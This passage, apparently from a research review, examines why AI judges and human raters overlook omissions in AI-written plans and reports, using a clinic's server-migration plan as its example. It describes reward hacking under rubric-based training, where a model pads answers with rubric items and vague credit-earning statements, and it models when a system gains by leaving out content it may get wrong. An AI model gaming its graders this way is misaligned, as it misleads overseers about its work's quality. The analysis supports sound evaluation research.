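| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% |
| o3-mini | 65.0% | 78.1% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9% | 21.9% | 17.3% |

The best models did well on number sequences, perhaps because many rose or fell in regular steps, which makes a gap easy to see. No model scored above 40% on pull requests. On poems, Mixtral scored lower than it would have by copying out the original. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

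To test whether deletion caused the difficulty, the researchers inserted lines from a Harry Potter dataset into poems and pull requests and asked three models to find those instead. All three scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on pull requests. When they looked for deleted lines in the same kinds of text, their scores ranged from 29.0% to 73.5%. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because a sentence about Harry Potter stands out in a poem or a piece of code. An extra line by the same poet would have been a fairer test.

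Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. The researchers suggest that once a model starts copying out a long missing passage, it can continue until it reaches a line that is still there, whereas scattered gaps keep interrupting it. If that is right, a single missing step in a plan would be hard for a model to notice.

### The attention explanation

The researchers suspect that the difficulty comes from attention, the mechanism most current language models use to draw on earlier text. For each word it processes, the model computes a query, compares it with a key for each earlier piece of text, and takes most of its information from the pieces whose keys match best. A deleted line still has a key in the original but none in the shortened copy. Nothing in the copy leads the model back to that line, much as a drawing of a car without a bumper does not prompt people to think of the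 bumper.

If this explanation is correct, putting something in each gap should help models notice it. The researchers tested this by marking every deletion with the words "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score without reasoning rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5% to 52.1%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. A row of ten underscores also helped, though less.

These gains are large, but they do not establish the cause. A marker shows where each gap is, which would help any reader, with or without this kind of attention. The researchers call their explanation an initial hypothesis, and they did not examine the models' attention directly. Even with the markers, Claude scored only 64.9% on pull requests, so locating the gaps was not its only difficulty.

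Letting two of the models reason before answering improved their scores by a modest 7.9% on average. The reasoning added about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per text, more than the average of 5,000 for the two versions and the instructions together. The researchers think the models may have been writing out the original again to find the gaps. That would be a sensible strategy, since a model that goes through the original line by line only has to check whether each line is in the copy.

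### Pairs of medical notes

Fox and colleagues studied a task closer to the rater's, in which an AI judge checks a medical note against the transcript. The lead author works for Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, and the paper recommends methods the company developed. The researchers have released their prompts, test notes and nearly all the judges' answers, so others can check most of the results.

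The researchers started with notes that they had checked against the transcripts and corrected. They then made copies with one planted error each. In 293 copies they removed a fact, and in 202 they added or altered something. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed copy below the original, counting a tie as half, so a judge that guessed would get 0.5. For example, one judge scored the copy with the omission lower in 27% of pairs and the same in 63%, which gives 0.585.

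The researchers tried eight versions of a simple judge, covering every combination of three choices. Each version looked either for false statements alone or for omissions as well, gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score out of 10, and answered either once or eight times. They scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The best version did somewhat better on critical facts (0.68) than on minor ones (0.57).

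In practice, a judge must decide whether to flag a note without a flawless copy to compare it with. The best of the judges that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the flawless ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two of the judges that answered yes or no flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the flawless ones.

The results on false statements have some outside support, since the same judge scored 0.83 on a separate collection of clinical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors. The researchers had no such collection for omissions, so the omission results depend on their own list of what each note should contain. However, they cite independent work by DeLucia and colleagues (2026), who found that AI judges were little better than chance at assessing whether a medical chatbot's answers were complete.

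### Remedies that failed

Most of the obvious remedies changed how often the judge flagged notes but did little to help it tell which notes had omissions. Asking it to look for omissions as well as false statements raised both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Asking for a score out of 10 lowered both. Combining eight answers made the judge only slightly better at telling the notes apart.

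Changing the prompt's wording helped in one case. Composo's commercial judge, whose prompt excludes omissions, flagged 16.4% of the notes that had them. Deleting the exclusion lowered this to 13.1%, while adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. The increase was a real improvement because the false-alarm rate was 12.1% with all three wordings, though that is still above the researchers' 10% limit.

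The researchers also used a program called GEPA, which tests a prompt on examples, examines the mistakes and rewrites the prompt. In the main trial, the rewritten prompts performed better on the consultations used to select them, but not on consultations the program had not used, where one prompt improved discrimination by 0.004 and another reduced it by 0.023.

A prompt from an earlier trial was more promising. It told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The judge did poorly at first because the researchers had given it no room to reason before answering, so it could not follow the instructions. When it could reason, its discrimination on notes set aside for testing rose from 0.55 to 0.67.

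Reasoning also raised a plain judge's discrimination from 0.57 to 0.67 on the same notes, but it barely helped a judge given a carefully written prompt and eight worked examples. With every prompt tested, reasoning improved performance on added and altered content too, so it did not close the gap between those errors and omissions.

### Listing facts, then checking each one

The most successful methods asked a series of questions about particular facts instead of asking "is anything missing?" In one method, called a pipeline, a language model lists the important facts from the transcript without seeing the note. Another step removes duplicates and unsupported facts and grades the importance of the rest. The judge then decides whether each fact is fully present, partly present or absent in the note, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

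The other method lists and checks in one step, using the prompt from the earlier trial and giving the judge room to reason. It flags a note if the judge scores the note below 10 out of 10 in at least two of three attempts. The table compares the two methods with the best of the eight simple judges.

| Method | Discrimination, omissions | Discrimination, added or altered content | Omissions detected | False alarms |
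|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple judge | 0.634 | 0.939 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline | 0.795 | 0.661 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 0.670 | 0.978 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt detects more omissions and costs about a tenth as much per note, but it returns only a number. The pipeline identifies the missing fact, which is more useful to someone who has to correct the note.

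Having the list accounts for only part of the improvement, and giving a separate verdict on each fact accounts for the rest. When the researchers gave a plain judge the pipeline's list but still asked for a single overall score, its discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Requiring a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list raised it to 0.79.

How the pipeline combines those verdicts also matters. With about 38 facts on the list, one missing fact lowers the share present by less than 3 percentage points, and many sound notes already lack a minor fact or two. In a test on 131 notes with omissions, flagging notes with a low share of facts present caught 7.6%. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%, with the same false-alarm rate. But across the full set of notes, extending the rule to moderately important facts raised the false-alarm rate from 2.7% to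 35.7%.

The pipeline might do well because it resembles the method the researchers used to build the test. Both begin by listing facts from the transcript, so they might share the same assumptions about what a note should contain. The researchers respond that a cruder method with different prompts achieved similar discrimination. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best simple judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the physician was one of the paper's authors.

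Even the better of the two methods misses 63% of the notes with omissions. Both do especially badly when the missing fact still appears elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged 4.

The thresholds also did not carry over to notes written by commercial scribes. On 261 of those notes, the single prompt flagged 85.1% of the ones with a confirmed omission, but also 44.2% of the others. Some of the others may also have had omissions, since the earlier audit had accepted only the clearest errors. After the researchers reset the threshold, the prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5.2% of the others. Anyone using such a judge would need to set its threshold on documents like their own.

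### Better results from another model

The results above from Fox and colleagues come from an OpenAI GPT judge. They repeated two of their eight designs with a Google Gemini model and found the same asymmetry. The Gemini judges scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content, but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions.

However, the better Gemini judge was usable on single notes. Across three runs, it detected 19.1% to 20.5% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate between 0.9% and 3.6%, which none of the eight GPT designs had managed. Gemini might be a better judge, or it might have benefited from reasoning, which the researchers could not turn off. The weakness varies with the model and its settings, so a result from one judge may not apply to another.

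The listing prompt worked about equally well with both. On the notes set aside for testing, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is newer than any model in *AbsenceBench*, detected only 34.4% of omissions, with 6.4% false alarms.

### Answer keys with extra and missing words

Chen and colleagues asked language models to correct answer keys for a vocabulary exercise by proposing words to remove or add. Each key was supposed to list all the words with a particular meaning, according to WordNet, a dictionary database. The researchers left some keys as they were, added two wrong words to others, and removed two correct words from the rest.

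The reviewers in the table below are three sizes of the model Qwen2.5, with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. The last two columns show the average number of unnecessary changes they made to each correct key.

| Reviewer | Extra words caught | Missing words restored | Unnecessary removals | Unnecessary additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 70.6% | 10.0% | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| 14 billion | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.83 | 1.18 |
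| 72 billion | 86.0% | 37.5% | 1.09 | 5.46 |

The two smaller models caught extra words about six or seven times as often as they restored missing ones. The largest model restored more of the missing words, but it also proposed more than five unsupported additions to each correct key. It may have found some of the missing words by suggesting so many. WordNet is incomplete, so some of the model's additions may have been valid.

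The results for extra words need a similar correction. The smaller models removed about two correct words from each error-free key, and the keys contained only three to eight words. A reviewer that removes words this often will catch some of the wrong ones by chance.

The researchers therefore ran the test again with a stronger reviewer, GPT-5.1, and subtracted its false alarms. They also used one of their exercises that provides a list of words and a rule, so the reviewer could check every word without having to think of the missing ones.

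| Exercise and planted error | Detected | False alarms on correct keys | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word rule, extra words | 94.3% | 64.0% | 30.3 points |
| Word rule, missing words | 63.6% | 54.4% | 9.2 points |
| Vocabulary, extra words | 85.8% | 65.4% | 20.4 points |
| Vocabulary, missing words | 56.9% | 84.2% | −27.3 points |

The 9.2-point difference for missing words in the first exercise is small enough to be due to chance. In the vocabulary exercise, GPT-5.1 proposed additions to keys that were correct more often than it restored missing words.

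This subtraction is harsh, though, because any unnecessary addition to a correct key counts as a false alarm, while a detection counts only if the reviewer names a word that the researchers removed. A reviewer that names a removed word more than half the time can identify some of what is missing, even if it also makes many bad suggestions. The negative figure means that the reviewer's additions are a poor sign that a key is incomplete, not that it finds missing words less often than random guessing would.

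Reasoning might improve these results. Letting GPT-5.1 reason first raised its F1 from 0.67 to 0.98 when it listed the words that fit a rule. Reasoning didn't help it write tests for computer programs, where it had to work out from a description what a correct program should do. Listing the required items for the clinic's plan is probably more like writing those tests.

Chen and colleagues also describe a school-assessment system in which an AI reviewed the answer keys in several rounds. With each round, wrong entries became less common and omissions more common. This fits the experiment, but the evaluator that classified the errors was unreliable. When it rechecked answers of this kind that it had failed, it failed them again only 25% of the time.

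### Results in the opposite direction

Fox and colleagues acknowledge one published result that is evidence against the view that omissions are harder for AI judges to notice. It comes from recent research on how reliable these judges are.

Their own experiments also show a reversal. The pipeline discriminated better on omissions (0.80) than on added or altered content (0.66), as did the cruder listing method (0.81 against 0.71). This makes sense because a judge that searches the note for each fact from the transcript does not have to examine statements that the note's writer invented. Similarly, a judge that checked the clinic's plan only against a list of required steps could find the missing restore test but overlook an instruction to wipe the old server too early.

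The single prompt avoided this problem and did very well on added or altered content, so listing facts does not always cause the problem. But the reversals show that what a judge misses depends partly on its procedure, so "AI judges miss omissions" is too general a conclusion.

### Why a similar pattern need not have the same cause

The AI judges' failures resemble omission neglect more than the feature-positive effect, because the judges read a document and gave a verdict without learning from feedback during the tests.

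Even there, the resemblance is weak evidence of a shared cause. To notice an omission, a reviewer has to think of the missing item, and that extra work could make any reviewer overlook omissions. We would therefore expect some similarity even if people and language models worked in completely different ways.

The proposed mechanisms also differ. Attention in a language model is a calculation that matches queries with keys, and it shares little with human attention beyond the name. Psychologists attribute human neglect of absences to causes such as the slow learning of "no" signals or the assumption that what is present is rare and informative. The attention explanation could be right about language models without applying to people.

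*AbsenceBench* goes further and suggests that models fail "for completely different reasons than humans do". Its evidence is that models are excellent at finding an odd sentence in a long text but poor at finding a deleted one. But the researchers did not test any people, so they cannot show that people would perform differently. Fox and colleagues also suggest that the asymmetry is characteristic of machines, but their evidence about people comes from the study of physicians, which had only four flawed drafts.

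The human tendency to overlook omissions could also affect AI judges indirectly, because language models learn from text that people wrote and developers often train them further on people's ratings. If human reviewers mostly comment on what a document contains, a model might learn to do the same. Chen and colleagues compared the base version of Qwen2.5 with a version trained further to follow instructions. The two were about equally poor at writing complete lists, with F1 scores of 0.384 and 0.382, so the further training doesn't seem to have caused that difficulty. But both versions had already learned from human writing, and the test involved writing lists, not reviewing them.

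A more useful comparison would give people and AI judges the same flawed documents and record which omissions each missed. For the clinic's rater, whether she and the judge miss the same things matters more than why. If the judge tends to overlook the same missing steps she does, its approval should give her little extra confidence in the plan.

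## What the evidence implies for people who rate AI plans and reports

If the clinic's rater gives the plan a high score, the developer's next round of training may make plans without a restore test slightly more common. The worry that this happens widely rests on three premises:

1. Raters score mainly what is on the page.
2. They catch omissions less often than commissions.
3. Their ratings decide which outputs developers reward and which plans people carry out.

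If all three premises are true, an AI system is penalized less for leaving something out than for getting it wrong, even when the two mistakes do equal harm. But there is a serious objection to each premise, and some recent training methods seem to push AI systems towards saying too much.

### Whether raters look beyond the page

People who use AI do sometimes consider what an answer lacks. *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026) reports that students judged whether an AI answer was sufficient for their task as well as correct, and asked for "more examples" when they found it thin. But an answer can seem complete and still leave something out, as the clinic's plan does.

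Developers can also put the question on the rating form. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes an AI system that writes long research reports, and its guidelines have evaluators check whether "obvious or significant pieces of information" are missing. *Dr. Bench* (2025), a test of similar systems, awards two points if a report avoids "missing important background or variables". These criteria prompt a rater to look for omissions without telling her what to look for. If she had not thought of the restore test, she would give the clinic's plan both points. *DEER* (2025) includes a criterion that is easier to apply, "Inclusion of requested items", but it would not catch the missing restore test because nobody at the clinic requested one.

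Raters do not entirely ignore what is missing. They can judge whether a document seems complete, and many forms include a question about this, but their judgement depends on what they already expect the document to contain.

### How often raters catch each kind of flaw

The claim that human raters catch fewer omissions than errors of commission has the weakest support of the three. In the study by Biro and colleagues, physicians caught about 30% of the omissions and 35% of the factual errors, but the researchers used only two drafts with omissions and two with factual errors.

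The evidence about AI reviewers is stronger. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading language models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all deletions. Seven is a small number, and Litvak did not measure false alarms, but the result is consistent with the weakness other tests have found in AI judges.

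Human raters may also be bad at catching errors that are on the page. The *Step-DeepResearch* report warns that accuracy is hard to check reliably in long, open-ended reports, and that checking it would take much more time and labour. A rater who cannot run the copy command may miss a fault in it as easily as she misses the absence of a restore test. If she catches few flaws of either kind, her ratings will be poor, but they won't favour plans that leave things out over plans that contain errors.

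### When leaving something out pays

Suppose the clinic's plan ought to contain a paragraph on the risks of the move, and an AI system that writes this paragraph gets it wrong with probability *q*. Raters catch errors at rate *c* and omissions at rate *m*, and they take off the same number of points for either. Writing the paragraph then costs the system *qc* of that penalty on average, and leaving it out costs *m*. Leaving it out scores better when *qc* > *m*, or

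*q* > *m*/*c*.

If *c* is 0.6 and *m* is 0.3, the threshold is 0.5, so the system would gain by leaving out any paragraph that it gets wrong more than half the time. If raters catch both kinds of flaw equally often, the threshold is 1 and the system never gains by leaving the paragraph out. Training adjusts the system towards whatever scores higher, so the system doesn't have to do this calculation.

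The result depends only on the ratio *m*/*c*. Raters who catch 30% of errors and 15% of omissions produce the same threshold as raters who catch twice as many of each. For human raters, this ratio is very uncertain. Biro and colleagues' figures give about 0.86, but even if we treat the physicians' 80 judgements as independent, a rough 95% range runs from 0.45 to 1.6. At 0.45, a system would gain by dropping paragraphs that it gets wrong about half the time, while at any ratio above 1 it would never gain by dropping a paragraph.

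The incentive to leave an item out also depends on how hard it is to get right. A competent system might make an error 5% of the time when writing a simple item, such as an instruction to restore the backup onto a spare machine. It would then gain by leaving the item out only if raters caught omissions less than a twentieth as often as errors. A forecast of how long the clinic could manage without its records is much easier to get wrong, so a system has more to gain by leaving it out. If no rater knows that an item is required, *m* is 0, and the system does better by leaving it out whenever there is any chance of error. But the gain is small for easy items. With *q* at 0.05 and *c* at 0.6, it is 3% of one penalty.

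Raters may not take off equal points for the two flaws. If omission bias led them to take off half as much for a noticed omission as for a noticed error, the threshold in the first example would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. They may also give credit just for including a paragraph. If that credit is worth a fraction *b* of the penalty, writing the paragraph scores *b* − *qc* and leaving it out scores −*m*, so the threshold becomes (*m* + *b*)/*c*. With *b* at 0.1, it rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. With *b* at 0.3, it reaches 1, so a fairly modest credit can cancel the incentive to leave the paragraph out.

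### The preference for longer answers

Raters seem to give this kind of credit. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several studies in which people comparing two answers tended to choose the longer one. AI judges often do the same. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that when AI judges ranked medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a ranking 1.31 places higher on one set of questions and up to three places higher in simulated conversations. Longer answers may contain more of what the reader needs, so some of this preference is probably justified.

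People may favor longer answers less than AI judges do. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) compared GPT-4o's choices with those of human raters and found 419 disagreements in its test sample. In 248 of them (59%), people preferred the concise answer and GPT-4o chose the longer one.

Preferring longer plans is a crude defence against omissions because it rewards any addition. A third page about the office network would raise the clinic plan's rating as much as a restore test would. If two drafts both lacked the test, a rater who favoured length would choose the longer one.

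Removing the preference for longer answers can also cause errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods of weakening the link between length and reward. Both more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people had favoured the longer answer, presumably because some of the extra length was useful.

### Second answers and expert raters

A rater who compares two plans can notice a gap in one because the other fills it, as people did with the two car descriptions. *PersEvalBench* (2026) found that AI evaluators benefit greatly from side-by-side comparison. Each of its 403 pairs matched an answer that appropriately used what the system knew about a user with one that did not, sometimes because it ignored something relevant. When five AI evaluators scored the answers one at a time, they gave the better answer a higher score in 63.0% of pairs and tied the two in 35.9%. When they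 saw the answers side by side, they chose the better one 89.0% of the time. Nobody has shown that human raters would benefit as much when looking for missing steps in a plan.

The benefit of comparing plans also depends on how often the system includes the item. Suppose it puts a restore test in 10% of its plans and the rater compares two independent drafts. There is an 81% chance that neither has the test and only an 18% chance that exactly one does. Comparison therefore helps least with the items the system omits most often. A second plan from a human administrator, or from a system with different habits, would be more likely to include the missing item.

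Even when only one plan has the test, the rater may focus on something else. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that comparison can magnify small and often unimportant differences, such as tone. Kivetz and Simonson also found that consumers relied heavily on features that both options had, so a rater might give more weight to a difference between the two schedules than to a test in only one plan.

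An expert is more likely to know that the test belongs there, but may still not know the particular task. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors look for bugs in computer code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about fifty minutes on each piece, yet they missed many bugs that AI critics caught. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with a particular software library. Similarly, a clinic manager with twenty years' experience may never have moved a database.

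### Rubrics that name the required items

A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, that a person or an AI judge marks as met or not met. If the clinic's rubric includes "restores the backup onto a spare machine", the rater only has to look for that test.

Developers now train AI systems on rubric scores, which can reverse the incentive to leave things out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical and science questions, with an AI judge's rubric scores as the reward. They used another model to sort 12,956 criteria from such rubrics by what each one checked. Criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that checked for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%.

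Three leading AI models then rated medical answers from before and after training on scales from 1 to 7, without seeing the rubric.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

When the three models judged by the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. In the calculation above, *m* is high for any item the rubric names, while *c* is low because few criteria check whether the content is true. The ratio can then exceed 1, so the system does better by writing something about every named item, even if what it writes is often wrong.

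This is the best evidence against the conclusion that training under-penalises omissions, but AI models made all the judgements. AI judges without a list often overlook omissions, so they may have undervalued what the longer answers added. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each version of the model only once, and they describe the link between the rubrics' emphasis and the fall in quality as a correlation. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) gives some independent support. It used one model to write rubrics and another to produce answers that exploited them, mostly by adding content and seldom by withholding it.

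### How a rubric can still miss an omission

A lenient judge can give credit for something the answer leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 criteria that the training judges had marked as met but all three stronger judges had rejected. In 32.9% of them, the criterion had more than one part and the answer satisfied only one. For example, a plan might get full credit for "backs up the database and tests the backup" when it only mentions making the backup. In another 17.9%, the judge had inferred a claim that the answer never stated.

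The quality of the judge makes a large difference. With a weaker training judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. That share stayed between 15% and 21% with a better training judge.

*MetaRubric* (2026) explains that training can reinforce generic statements if they earn the same credit as the specific action the rubric requires. The calculation above compared writing a specific paragraph with writing nothing, but a system can also write "the technician will ensure that backups are reliable". That sentence is almost impossible to get wrong and may earn the credit for a restore test, so it could score better than either.

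A human rater may be stricter about such wording. *Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research* (2026) compared an AI judge with a human evaluator on only three clinical research reports. On a completeness checklist, the AI judge gave the reports an average of 96%, while the human gave them 82%. For example, the AI judge accepted a statement that the computer code was "available upon request", but the human wanted a public copy.

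Scoring rules can also hide a serious omission among good items. *Thomson* (2026) scores research reports on required items and optional "helpful" ones:

completeness = (required items met + helpful items met) ÷ (all required items + helpful items met).

A plan that met nine of ten required items but lacked the restore test would score 90%. If it also met five helpful items, it would score 14 out of 15, or 93%, although the clinic would be no safer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers a partial remedy called a failure clause, a condition under which a whole group of criteria counts as unmet, whatever else the answer contains. Its example from medicine is advice that delays urgent care. For the clinic, the condition could be that the plan has the technician wipe the old server before anyone has restored the backup.

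### Who puts the item on the list

None of this helps if the rubric's writers didn't think of the restore test. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) calls this fault "Missing Criteria", meaning that the task implies a requirement the rubric gives a grader no way to check.

Researchers have tried several ways to make the lists more complete. For *Thomson*, the question writers researched each question themselves before listing what a good answer needed. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) used expert-written criteria for 101 research tasks, and the best AI systems met only about 67% of the criteria. The shortfall includes weak reasoning and poor citations as well as omissions, but it suggests that experts can name many requirements that current reports do not meet.

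*RubricAtlas* (2026) takes its questions from existing expert reports of the same type. It treats a question as consensus if most of the reports address it, and gives the other questions twice as much weight in the score. An item that most experts leave out can therefore still count, but only if at least one of them wrote it down. Old plans for moving databases would very likely include a restore test, but not the laboratory that sends results to this clinic's old server.

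*Rubricon* (2026) looks for gaps in the rubric itself. It starts with an answer that satisfies the current rubric, has a reviewer list what the answer still lacks, and turns the valid omissions into new criteria. Its instructions exclude steps that matter only to one approach, which should keep the list from growing without limit. But the reviewer still has to think of each missing item.

If the reviewer is a language model, it may overlook the same things as the system that wrote the plan. Gaps in an AI-written standard can also affect a model trained on it. Chen and colleagues trained models on an exercise with a known set of right answers, using either AI-written or complete answer keys as the reward. The models trained with AI-written keys were 1.9 percentage points less accurate, and the difference appeared in all six pairs of training runs. A gap in an answer key makes training reject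 correct answers, while a gap in the clinic's rubric would make it accept incomplete plans, but in both cases the model learns from a faulty standard.

### Whether AI critiques help people find omissions

An AI critique can identify a missing item that the rater hadn't thought of and the rubric doesn't include. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this with short summaries of stories and articles. People listed every flaw they could find, and some also saw eight critiques by a language model. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to detect. People found 27% of these flaws on their own and 45% with the critiques.

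Most of the model's critiques pointed out something the summary left out. For example, one summary of a story's setting did not mention that the setting was a video game. Critiques of omissions also increased the most when people had the model's help. The summary's writer judged 71% of people's critiques valid when they had help and 73% when they did not, so people were not simply accepting everything the model suggested. The help also lowered the average score for summaries written by the model, from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

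These results suggest that critiques can help people notice omissions, but the participants had the source text and could check whether a suggested omission was real. The clinic's rater has no such text, so she would have to decide whether a database move needs what the critique proposes.

In the next well-known test, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise computer code. People who worked with it wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone. Their critiques also contained more invented problems, but fewer than the model's own. CriticGPT attached each comment to a quoted passage, which works better for errors in the text than for missing steps. A critic could still attach "nobody tests this" to the clinic's line about the backup, but the format does not prompt it to. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

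*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to present an AI checker's help to people judging the accuracy of AI-written sentences. The checker alone was right 87.7% of the time. When people took over the sentences on which it was least confident, the combined accuracy rose to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when those people also saw the search results and quoted evidence that the checker had found. Showing them the checker's verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much. The evidence stopped helping as they gained practice.

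Each person in that study judged one sentence at a time, so the study could not measure omissions. If the result also holds for omissions, seeing ONC's line about testing backups next to the plan's paragraph on the backup would help the clinic's rater more than a message that the plan is 95% complete.

*ExCritique* (2026) found that people identified more problematic AI-written explanations with an interactive critique tool than with a simpler one, but it covered problems in general rather than omissions specifically. The most direct recent evidence on omissions is still a small study by Bedi and colleagues, in which highlighting helped clinicians who also had a source to check against.

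### What critiques can cost

A critic can wrongly report that something is missing. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists examined AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. The study records 37 cases in which the AI reviewer said something was missing from a paper that did include it, sometimes in another section or in the supplementary material. A rater can dismiss such a claim by finding the passage, but that takes time, and a rater in a hurry might mark down a complete plan.

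Critiques can also direct a rater's attention. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests that a detailed AI critique influences which issues human supervisors consider. If the critic listed six small gaps in the clinic's plan but overlooked the restore test, the rater might check those six and feel that she had dealt with omissions. Using several critics would help somewhat, since Litvak's systems together caught many more errors than any one did alone, but they still missed the seven deletions.

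Once someone has named a gap, raters may give it too much weight. Kim and Hedgcock found in *The Mere Search Effect* (2025) that consumers who had to search for a missing product feature relied on it more in their decisions. Wright, Clarkson and Kardes proposed in *The Effects of Omitting-Then-Revealing Product Attribute Information* (2015) that revealing omitted information makes people overcorrect for its absence. Overweighting the restore test would do little harm, because it deserves a lot of weight. Overweighting would matter more if the critic had complained about a missing network diagram.

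### What the clinic's rater would need

The rater has to get the idea of a restore test from somewhere other than the plan, such as ONC's checklist, an administrator who has seen a backup fail, a fuller plan for a similar move, or an AI critic that happens to mention it. She should have that idea before she starts reading the plan.

She should then look for each item separately and mark the line where the plan provides it. If no line covers the restore test, the plan omits it. If the only related line is "the technician will ensure that backups are reliable", she can ask who will restore what, onto which machine, and when. This takes longer than forming an overall impression, so it makes sense mainly for plans that could do serious damage.

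She might also find the gap without a list by starting from the step that nobody can undo, which in this plan is the technician wiping the old server after two weeks. She can ask what the clinic must know before he does that. It must know that every record has survived in the new system or in a backup that opens, so she can look for a step that confirms this. Nobody seems to have tested this method on raters, but it lets her start from something the plan states.

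If a rater notices that a plan lacks a necessary step, but the rating form averages that flaw with thirty sensible steps, her finding will have little effect on training. The form should let her reject the plan for that flaw alone and record the reason, so that the developer can add the missing step to the rubric for similar plans.

The laboratory that still sends results to the old server's address is harder to catch, because even an AI critic would not have that information unless someone had supplied it. The rater would have to ask the clinic's staff or check the old server's records to find out who still connects to it.
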